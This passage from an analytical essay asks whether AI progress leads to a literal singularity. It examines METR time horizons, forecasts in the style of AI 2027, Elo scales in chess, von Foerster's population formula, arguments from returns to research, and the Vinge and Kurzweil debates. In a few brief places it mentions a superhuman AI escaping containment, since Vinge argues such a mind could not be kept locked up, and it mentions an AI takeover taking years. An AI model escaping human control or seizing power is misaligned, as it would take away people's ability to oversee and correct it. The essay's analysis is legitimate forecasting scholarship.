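| 30 | 9,100 | 99.99% | 93% |
| 40 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

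On one-hour tasks, almost all the improvement comes in the first 20 months, and the horizon's approach to infinity is hardly noticeable. On projects that would take a person half a working year, the AI goes from nearly always failing to usually succeeding between months 20 and 30. That would be a very large practical change, and it happens while the horizon is still finite. Nothing notable happens at month 40 on either kind of task.

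In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the blogger titotal argued that the forecast's accelerating curve was bound to reach infinity within a few years, that the forecast gave little reason for choosing that shape, and that the curve, when extended backwards, matched METR's record of earlier models poorly.

The date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon, which adds to the first objection. Suppose today's agents could manage only one-second tasks, and the first doubling still took four months. The horizon would still become infinite at month 40, and it would reach 1,000 hours at month 36 instead of month 26. If every doubling took four months, starting at one second would delay the 1,000-hour mark by nearly four years. A forecaster who uses the accelerating curve therefore relies mostly on an assumption about how fast doubling times shrink, and very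 little on what current systems can do.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the forecast, but he defended the possibility of accelerating growth. One argument is that each doubling of task length demands fewer new skills than the last. An agent may have to learn to plan and to check its own work to go from one-day tasks to two-day tasks, but one that can already manage a one-year project may need little more to manage a two-year one. The other argument is that an AI that could match people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, yet would need only roughly human ability. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

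Lifland, Kokotajlo and others used this reasoning in the AI Futures Model, which they published in December 2025. The model relates the horizon to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. By default, each doubling of the horizon requires less additional progress than the last, so the horizon can become infinite at a finite level of effective compute. The model tracks later AI progress with other measures, including research taste (the skill of choosing good experiments), so an infinite horizon doesn't imply infinite ability.

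This answers the complaint that an infinite horizon is absurd, but it is less convincing as an argument that human-level AI must have one. The people in METR's data had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, so an AI that exactly matched them would have the same horizon. Those people differed in ability and may not represent what a determined expert could finish, but the definition requires a human comparator who hardly ever fails, however long the project. A horizon at a given success rate is infinite only if success stays at or above that rate for tasks of every length. An AI that caught and repaired most of its mistakes might level off at 85% success, which would give it an infinite 80% horizon but a finite 90% horizon.

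Current agents seem a long way from this. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of increasing length and found that reliability per step never reached 100 per cent on any task that wasn't trivial for the model. If errors aren't corrected, the chance of success falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. Even at 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent completes 8 steps about 92 per cent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 per cent.

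The writer Ramez Naam raises a more practical objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares the projections with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. The length of real tasks that the AI could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Naam attributes part of the gap to the fact that benchmarks use tidy, automatically scored tasks. His comparison covers only a few months and different work from METR's, so it provides little evidence about whether the horizon could eventually become infinite. But it is evidence against reading the projected horizons as the length of job an employer could give to an AI.

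### Chess on two scales

The same progress can also look explosive or steady depending on the scale, even when nothing becomes infinite. In January 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His first chess post plotted the Elo ratings of the best programs over more than thirty years. Elo is the usual rating system in chess, and a player rated 100 points above another is expected to score 64 per cent in games between them. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms grew exponentially.

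Felten considered what would happen if designing better machines were like playing chess, with the speed of improvement proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He didn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he found it plausible and thought the burden of proof was on those who expected an explosion.

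Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo was really an exponential rise in quality. Ord makes this point precisely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength, a more basic quantity defined so that the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. The same game results therefore show a linear rise in Elo, of about 50 points a year, and an exponential rise in strength, with the programs' odds against a fixed opponent growing by about a third every year and tenfold every eight years.

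Taking the logarithm of a measure that grows exponentially always gives one that grows linearly. If A = e^(kt), then log A = kt, so equal percentage gains become equal steps. Felten conceded in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that any measure that grows linearly can be turned into one that grows exponentially, and the reverse. He still considered Elo the natural scale because chess organisations had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of player evenly along it, 200 points apart.

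That is a good reason to rank players by Elo, but it doesn't show how much faster a better machine would design its successor. If design speed rises in proportion to something like Elo, Felten's T log T follows. Suppose it rises in proportion to strength instead. Computing power doubled about every 18 months, and programs gained about 75 points in that time, so strength grew as roughly the 0.6 power of computing power. If algorithms improved equally fast, the exponent for the two inputs combined is only about 0.3. A feedback exponent of 0.6 or 0.3 gives growth slower than an exponential, so on these figures Felten's doubt about an explosion still holds, though growth would curve upward more than his nearly straight line.

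Strength has no special status in chess either. Its fourth power ranks every player in the same order, and using that for design speed would put the exponent above 1 in both cases and produce a vertical asymptote. Choosing between these versions would require measuring how research output changes with the researcher's ability, which chess results don't show.

### Which changes of scale keep a singularity

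Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it doesn't remove a vertical asymptote. If A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years, the base-10 logarithm of A is 1 at year 9, 2 at year 9.9 and 3 at year 9.99. It climbs far less than A does, but it still passes every finite level before year 10. Ord calls two measures "similar" if growth without bound in either one implies growth without bound in the other. If two measures are similar, either both reach a singularity on the same date or neither does.

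Whether growth is super-exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that starts at 10 and is squared every year outgrows every exponential, but its logarithm runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which is ordinary exponential growth. A claim that AI progress is super-exponential must therefore specify the scale, whereas a vertical asymptote persists across a wide range of scales.

Measuring ability on a scale with a finite maximum, such as a success rate, removes an asymptote. Converting a test score into the odds of a right answer can create one, because the odds are infinite at 100 per cent. Any system that gets full marks on a given date will then have a vertical asymptote at that date. Counting time in doublings instead of months can also remove an asymptote. In Solomonoff's series, computing speed is infinite after 48 months, but after n doublings it is 2^n times its starting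 value, which is finite for every n.

In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, part of Felten's CITP series, an AI's error rate falls exponentially, so the number of decisions it makes per error rises exponentially. The values of a right and a wrong answer are fixed, so the average value of a decision has a maximum. If a right answer is worth $1 and a wrong one nothing, cutting errors from 10 per cent to 1 per cent adds 9 cents per decision, and removing the rest adds only 1 cent more. Felten notes that a better solution to one task may make others possible, which the model leaves out. The 1,000-hour project in the earlier table is an example, because even a small error rate on short tasks can ruin a long one.

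Measures can also differ because one covers less than another. Ord suggests that even unlimited effective compute might not make an AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance could level off where no such check exists. METR's November update included some work without such a check. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful, and that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could in principle reach an infinite horizon on checkable software tasks and still be poor at both kinds of work.

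Ord also doubts that an infinite horizon would do much to drive an intelligence explosion. The horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, but a singularity in the self-improvement loop requires each round to take less time than the last. An AI that never failed at a two-year research project could still take months to finish it.

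## Do measured trends point to a vertical asymptote?

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a singularity from data gave Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published it in *Science* in 1960. Their formula for world population reached infinity on that date. The day has now passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

### A formula for world population

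Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each additional fly slows the growth of the population, which levels off along an S-curve. Von Foerster's group proposed that people are different because they communicate. A larger population can form larger coalitions against hunger and other hazards, so its proportional growth rate might rise with its size. They wrote this as

dN/dt = aN^(1 + 1/k)

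where N is the population and a and k are constants. This is the feedback equation with p = 1 + 1/k. The group fitted its solution to 24 published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The feedback exponent comes out at 2.01, almost exactly that of the hyperbola 10/(10 − t). The typical error was about 7 per cent, over a period in which the formula has the population growing nearly thirtyfold.

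The paper gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming an exact day was showmanship. The day was also von Foerster's birthday, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he did not really expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads the paper as tongue-in-cheek because its closing pages discuss how society might hold the population steady.

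The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% |

For three decades the population forecast was too low. The demographer Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would show the forecast to be unreliable in record time (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). But a 1987 article listed on the website of the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

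SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994. The formula and the real population were so close then that the choice of population estimate could account for the difference.

Growth had left the curve much earlier. In the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it keeps rising. IBTimes UK, citing ABC News, reports that the real rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, when the formula required only about 1.6 per cent. The real rate then fell while the required rate rose, and the two crossed in the mid-1970s. By then the population was so far above the formula's figure that it took nearly twenty more years to fall below it. The mathematician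 and biologist Joel Cohen said that von Foerster's picture was right just at the moment when it stopped being right, in comments to *Popular Science* that appear in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. The 1960 paper recommended roughly halving the birth rate and said this would require deliberate control, perhaps by taxing large families. According to SciTechDaily, today's birth rate is slightly under half that of 1960. Neither the equation nor the 1,900 years of data behind it included any reasons why people might choose smaller families.

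### Dates from longer histories

Michael Kremer tested his population model in a 1993 study using population estimates going back a million years. He found that growth rates rose roughly in line with population over that period, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He also used a test that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the more populous regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 their technology ranked in the order of their populations. Kremer did not predict a date when population would become infinite. In his fuller model, fertility falls once people become rich enough, and population growth slows.

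In 2001, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted curves with a finite-time singularity to world population, world economic output and stock-market indices. They found that population and output were both compatible with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They already knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and took this as a sign that the world had begun its transition to another regime, about eighty years before a singularity that the real quantities would not reach.

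David Roodman's 2020 study used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. Earlier fits treated every departure from the curve as measurement error. Roodman's model allows real shocks, such as wars and plagues, whose effects carry forward into later growth, so it gives a probability distribution for the date when output would become infinite, with a median of 2047. Roodman did not expect infinite output, and he thought the result was better evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long run than that it will explode around the predicted date.

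These dates depend heavily on ancient figures that nobody measured. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people for the year 1, while the series Kremer used has 170 million. The 7 per cent error in the 1960 paper is therefore only the curve's distance from one set of guesses, and the true error could be much larger. Output figures are worse, because before about 1500 they are mostly population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence, so they can't independently confirm a pattern in population. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2020 that without the unreliable early figures there is little evidence to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from slow growth followed by a single jump, the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson, an economist, had earlier fitted the long record with a few exponential periods, each much faster than the last, which produce a curve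 that doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

Even if the figures are correct, they determine the date only loosely. *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the 1960 formula, notes that a date around 2100 also gives a reasonable fit by eye if k is raised to 1.17. This lowers the feedback exponent p from 2.01 to about 1.85, so a small change in the shape of the curve delays the date by about seventy years.

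### Felten and Christiano

Edward Felten opened the Princeton CITP series that includes his chess argument with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He wrote there that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially, and that even super-exponential growth need not produce a literal singularity. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the first claim seemed mistaken. He said the world economy had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. Annual population growth, for example, had risen from 0.001 per cent to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent. He accepted that growth rates could not rise forever, but asked whether the economy still had room to reach 10 or 100 per cent a year. He thought most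 people would call a very large rise in growth rates a singularity.

Christiano had the stronger case on the history. Even if the ancient data contain large errors, growth of about 1 per cent a year can't have lasted long in the distant past, because a population growing at that rate becomes more than 20,000 times larger in a thousand years. Super-exponential growth has therefore happened, and forecasters can't dismiss it as unprecedented. But Felten's second claim is correct, as the A log A example showed, and the most recent decades support his position. Since 1950, economies have had far more researchers and computers than before, but growth hasn't accelerated as the longer record would suggest.

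The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of that acceleration in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He reasoned that cheap computing can drive explosive growth only if it readily substitutes for other inputs. If it does, computing's share of the economy should rise as computing gets cheaper, and so should the share of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. If it doesn't, the tasks computers can't do will hold the economy back, however cheap computing becomes. Most of his tests were negative. A few trends pointed towards a singularity, but so slowly that extrapolating them put it many decades away. His data predate today's AI systems, which substitute for kinds of labour that earlier computers could not. The tests are still worth repeating, since a rise in computing's share of income would be a warning that doesn't depend on measuring intelligence.

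### How fast AI is improving

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reported that the best score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. Growth in the best score therefore sped up once, and the score has since risen in nearly a straight line.

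A hyperbola would look different. Like Elo, the index is closely related to the logarithm of the odds of success, so a straight line on it can correspond to exponential growth in something else. But taking a logarithm doesn't remove a vertical asymptote. On a hyperbola, the slope of the logarithm is inversely proportional to the time left, so if the slope nearly doubles, nearly half of the remaining time has gone. The slope should then keep rising, and faster than before. In Epoch's figures it has stayed about the same, which suggests a one-off cause, such as the arrival of reasoning models trained to work through problems step by step.

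METR's time horizons look more like acceleration, but their doubling time seems to have fallen and then stopped falling. In its January 2026 notes on the revised task suite, METR put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A hyperbola requires shrinking doubling times, but these three periods overlap, and a single change of pace in 2024 would produce the same sequence. In March, METR also found a modelling problem that had raised recent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates are longer than 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May, using METR's 80% horizons, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in June that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months. These two figures come from different calculations, so they can't establish whether the doubling time has stopped falling.

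A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and about five-hundredfold in three. But AI companies have been increasing their spending on computing power and researchers throughout this period, and fast-growing inputs can produce rapid exponential growth without any feedback from AI to research. A trend in capability can't show how much of the growth comes from these inputs and how much from feedback. Separating the two requires knowing how AI research responds to additional effort.

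### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the response will weaken. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level general intelligence, but objects to the next step, in which they improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Such growth has to continue for a long time, and he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence.

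Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, an effect that β represents in Jones's equation. New drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took more and more research from 1971 to 2014, and the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. He thinks the difficulty comes from the problems, not the people working on them, so giving the work to AI would not remove it.

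Bottlenecks are another reason. If nine tenths of a process can be made arbitrarily fast but the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He adds that AI hardware needs factories, energy and raw materials, and that physical limits eventually stop transistors from shrinking. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

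Thorstad uses these points against the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computer science, before researchers could have used up the easy ideas. It shows at most that returns were high then, and gives no reason to think they stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

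This last objection seems right, and it applies to every fitted curve in this section. The argument from diminishing returns is less decisive, because diminishing returns are compatible with a singularity. Thorstad himself notes that Roodman and others include them in their models. The outcome depends on whether research gets harder faster than the supply of researchers grows, which the returns ratio measures.

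His own example of Moore's law illustrates the difference. In Jones's equation, if efficiency grows at a steady rate, the returns ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, and an eighteenfold increase in effort makes 4.2, so the ratio is about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If faster chips could have done all the research needed to design and make still faster chips, chip research would have had a feedback exponent well above 1 despite the eighteenfold fall in productivity. They couldn't, and the physical limits Thorstad describes would have stopped the process at some point, but the fall in productivity alone would not have.

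The ratio is very different in other fields. Thorstad takes the Moore's law figure from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose figures for the United States economy as a whole imply a ratio of only about a third. Either side can therefore find a favourable precedent, so AI research has to be measured directly.

Thorstad's remaining points also need qualification. A bottleneck that limits the speed-up to ten times rules out an infinity but still allows dramatic change, and researchers can sometimes replace the slow step with a different method. The claim that intelligence grows slowly compared with computing power depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, as the chess ratings showed. Comparing intelligence with design ability would also require knowing how research output changes along that scale. If Christiano is right about history, the prior probability of accelerating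 growth is higher than Thorstad suggests. None of this shows that AI will have a long period of accelerating growth, and Thorstad is entitled to ask for evidence that it will.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Ege Erdil and co-authors (2024) developed methods for estimating how much progress research effort produces and applied them to software. For Stockfish, a leading chess program with an unusually good record of its development, they found a ratio of about 0.8, which would mean no singularity because it is below 1. Estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1, but the data were so sparse that most of the ranges include values both above and below 1.

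Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) focused on the software behind AI, which has needed less computing power each year to achieve the same training result. They thought the ratio could well be above 1. In a related analysis, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers completely different futures. Suppose λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, is 0.6, and that AI takes over all the research at a time when efficiency is doubling every year. The simple continuous model then gives:

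| Returns ratio | Feedback exponent p | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | never |
| 1.2 | 1.1 | about 14 years |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | about 3 years |

The dates in the last column are only illustrative, because each round of research takes time and a constant ratio is only an assumption. Davidson and Houlden assume that the ratio declines as software approaches its limits. Even so, the table shows how little the present estimates rule out. The ratio must also fit the actual mix of inputs. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and if its supply grows slowly, a large increase in AI labour might add little. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) examined this using data from four leading AI companies. Under one way of counting experiments, more researchers could largely make up for less computing power. Under another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow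 along with the largest models, they could hardly make up for it.

A more direct test is whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people supervising. It had earlier said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people set the priorities. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

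The share of work led by AI rose steeply, from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, but it can't exceed 100 per cent, so its growth will have to slow whatever happens to the pace of research. The share is also a poor guide to how much research has sped up so far. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go about a third faster. At a share of 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Small increases near 100 per cent therefore matter far more than the large early rise, and they depend on the hard final tasks that Thorstad calls bottlenecks.

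### A date from one series

In early 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen calculated the date of the singularity to the millisecond, as a half-serious exercise. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* uses five series: scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test; the amount of AI text a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI; and the share of code written by the assistant Copilot. To each series Pedersen fitted a curve of the form

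x = k/(t* − t) + c

with a separate k and c for each series and one date t* for all of them.

Pedersen's calculation gave no date at first. Straight lines fitted the five series best, and a hyperbola whose infinity lies very far away is practically a straight line over any short period, so the calculation put t* at the end of whatever range he allowed. He then checked each series separately for a finite date that fitted better than the dates around it. Only the paper counts had one, so he used that series alone, which gave a Tuesday in 2034.

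Pedersen shows that removing the paper counts moves the date back to the edge of the search range, while removing any other series changes nothing. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, he corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. He concludes that the accelerating series measures human excitement about AI, and that the machines are improving steadily.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code can't exceed 100 per cent, so neither series could have approached infinity even if AI had. Pedersen also had only two data points for Copilot. He took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

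The paper counts have a different problem. Pedersen compared hyperbolas with a straight line, and any series that curves upward will beat a line. Consider a quantity that simply doubles every year: 1 at year 0, 2 at year 1 and 4 at year 2. All three points lie exactly on the curve

12/(4 − t) − 2

which is infinite at year 4. The quantity is growing exponentially and will never be infinite, but the fit is perfect and the date is two years away. At year 3 the quantity is 8, where the curve gives 10. A forecaster who drops the oldest point and fits the latest three, 2, 4 and 8, gets a new curve, again perfect, with infinity at year 5. The date will always be two years away.

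Any fitted date can therefore be checked by repeating the fit as new data arrive. The date should settle if growth is hyperbolic, but will keep receding if growth is exponential or slower. Von Foerster's group used a version of this check to support their forecast. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own margin was about ten years. The errors shrank as they should have, but the forecast still failed because the check can only use data from before growth changed. The dates have receded since 1960, and the two later studies of population and output put infinity around 2050. However, their data and methods differ too much from the 1960 paper's to make this a clean test.

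### Why more data won't settle it

Whether a curve has a vertical asymptote depends on how it behaves at every level of capability up to infinity. The time to infinity, introduced earlier as a sum over all the steps up, can be divided at the highest level anyone has observed, A₁:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A) from A₀ to A₁ + ∫ dA/f(A) from A₁ to infinity

Data can help estimate the first part, the time that growth from A₀ to A₁ has taken, which is always finite. Whether a singularity exists depends entirely on the second part, for which there are no observations.

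A measure that has grown continuously from 1 to 100, at exactly 10 per cent of its size a year, will never reach infinity if it keeps following that rule. If its growth becomes proportional to its square from 100 onward, starting at the present speed, it will reach infinity in ten years. Both futures are consistent with every past measurement and with the present rate of growth. Similarly, a measure that has exactly followed 10/(10 − t), with t in years, up to 100 will reach infinity in about five weeks if the rule continues, but never if growth becomes exponential tomorrow.

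A slowdown doesn't rule out a singularity either. World population fell in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed a large share of the people in Europe and Asia. Accelerating growth then resumed and continued for more than five centuries, although an observer in 1400 would have had good reason to think it was over.

Within the range they cover, measurements can rule out a particular curve, as they did the population formula, and can be used to test whether the growth rate has been rising. This test takes a great deal of data when feedback is weak. With a feedback exponent of 1.1, the growth rate rises by only 26 per cent while capability grows tenfold, and doubles only after capability has grown a thousandfold. A change in investment or in the choice of benchmarks could easily hide or create a difference of that size.

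Knowing the mechanism behind a trend can sometimes rule out an infinity that fits the data well. According to The Week, demographers who read the 1960 paper pointed out that a population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This is the same kind of lower limit as a minimum generation time in AI research, and it was a sound reason to reject an infinite population while the curve still fitted. But it didn't help predict when growth would depart from the curve. In the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite, so doublings become shorter than nine months only in the spring of 2025, with about 120 billion people alive. The real population had fallen behind the curve more than thirty years earlier.

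## Is the singularity a point of infinity or a limit on foresight?

Many people who expect a singularity use the word to mean a limit on foresight, not an infinity. They often call this limit an event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole that no light can cross from the inside. This version of the idea comes mainly from Vinge's 1993 essay.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge thought the steady improvement of computer hardware would lead to minds more intelligent than people within thirty years, perhaps in a single computer, in a large network, or in people closely linked to their machines. He also listed a biological route, improving the human brain. He said he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

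Vinge then argued that such minds would take over invention and speed it up. Natural selection tests new designs on living animals. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge argued that machines able to run such simulations faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. They would also build their own successors, at shorter and shorter intervals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might then arrive within a century.

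From this he concluded that existing models of the future must fail. He did not explain the link, but those models generally assume that people make the important decisions at a human pace. He thought science-fiction writers had run into the problem first. They had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away.

Forecasts could fail at a singularity because events move too fast for people to follow, or because the minds shaping those events are too capable for people to anticipate. Only the first reason involves a growth curve, since a machine that planned much better than any person would be hard to predict even if it never improved again.

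Yet Vinge's essay contains several forecasts about life after the singularity. He expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also argued that nobody could keep such a mind locked up for long. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards has about 19,000 years to plan for every week that passes outside. Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly" superhuman. He thought the stronger kind much harder to imagine, since speeding up a dog's mind would not give it human insights.

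Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity did not happen. If engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware, its performance would level off, and the result would be a golden age with no further progress. A horizontal asymptote would therefore model this outcome rather than the singularity.

### Three schools that disagree

Yudkowsky divided writers on the singularity into three schools in a September 2007 blog post (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007). He attributed to each a modest core claim and a bolder one.

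| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | New technology speeds up the development of more, so the recent past is a poor guide to the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions, including AI, fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes equal intelligence, so the future after it is wholly unpredictable | Vinge |
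| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds are better at raising intelligence further | Each improvement leads to more than one other of similar size, and ability surges far past the human level until it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky held that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law to 2099 and describes the computers of that year. If AI passes the human level well before then, the event-horizon school must reject the forecast, because it depends on what superhuman minds will do. The explosion school must reject it as too slow, because machines would by then be doing the research at machine speed. These two schools also conflict with each other, because the explosion school predicts that ability will surge until it reaches physical limits, while the event-horizon school holds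 that this period can't be predicted.

None of the three strong claims includes an infinity. The first usually involves an exponential, the second is about foresight, and the third ends at a ceiling. Sandberg complained that the word "singularity" leads people to assume a mathematical singularity and dismiss the subject as unphysical.

Writers still merge the schools. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later blog post, concludes that the accelerating change and event horizon schools were both right. Its author argues that larger AI models have gradually made more tasks possible, with no single leap to superhuman ability, and that the energy needs of ordinary computers will make a takeover take years. In the comments, a reader objects that a takeoff lasting a week would still be an explosion in Vinge's sense, meaning both an asymptote and a point past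 which people can neither see nor plan. But a week-long takeoff can be too fast to plan for without having an asymptote.

### Kelly and Kurzweil

In 2006 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, criticized the idea in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, and Kurzweil replied that May. Kelly mainly argued that an exponential curve has no special point, so the stretch that looks nearly vertical is always the latest one on the graph. He called the singularity a "traveling mirage" that moves with the observer.

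Kelly also criticised Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biological and technological history. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil stopped some decades before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found the singularity happening then.

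Suppose, as a simplified example, that events happened 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gap after each event is 90 per cent of its age, so the points lie on a straight line. Extending the line puts further events 10 years ago, one year ago, five weeks ago and so on, with infinitely many before today. A logarithmic scale has no zero, so the line never reaches the present. The resulting vertical asymptote falls on today's date because the chart counts years back from today.

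Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that Kelly had the wrong metaphor. Kurzweil meant the event horizon of a black hole, where density is large but finite and an outsider has difficulty seeing further. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he thought smooth growth could still be explosive once it reached a level that mattered. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later it doubled from 10 million to 20 million, which looks identical on a logarithmic plot but had far greater consequences. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A straight line can be worth extending if the vertical axis is logarithmic and the time axis is linear, but even then the forecaster has to check that the technology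 won't reach its limits.

Kurzweil was right about the extension, and Kelly's explanation of it was wrong. Kelly claimed that any plot with two logarithmic scales shows a singularity at the present. But evenly spaced events would give a level line, and if the gaps had halved every thousand years and were now ten years long, the points would flatten out at ten. The infinity appears only if the gaps shrink in proportion to the time left.

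But Kurzweil's defence also removes most of the chart's value as evidence for a date. Measuring from 2040 instead of 2006 would change the age of a 10,000-year-old event by less than half a per cent, so the ancient events fit almost any date in the coming centuries. Recent events could narrow the range, but the chart-maker chose which ones to include, and people tend to remember recent history in finer detail.

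Kelly showed that an exponential cannot supply a date, and Kurzweil showed that this doesn't rule out an important threshold. Water that cools at a steady rate still freezes at a particular temperature because of its properties, though nothing in the temperature record marks the moment. Kurzweil therefore needed to explain, separately from his curves, what AI does at a given level. He predicted that researchers would work out within about twenty years how the brain operates, and run its methods on much faster hardware. Kelly doubted that this would be enough. He argued that a chimpanzee is far more intelligent than an ant and still can't build a mind more intelligent than its own, and that people only assume they can do better. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack the hands and brains to create technology, which explains their failure but doesn't establish that people will succeed.

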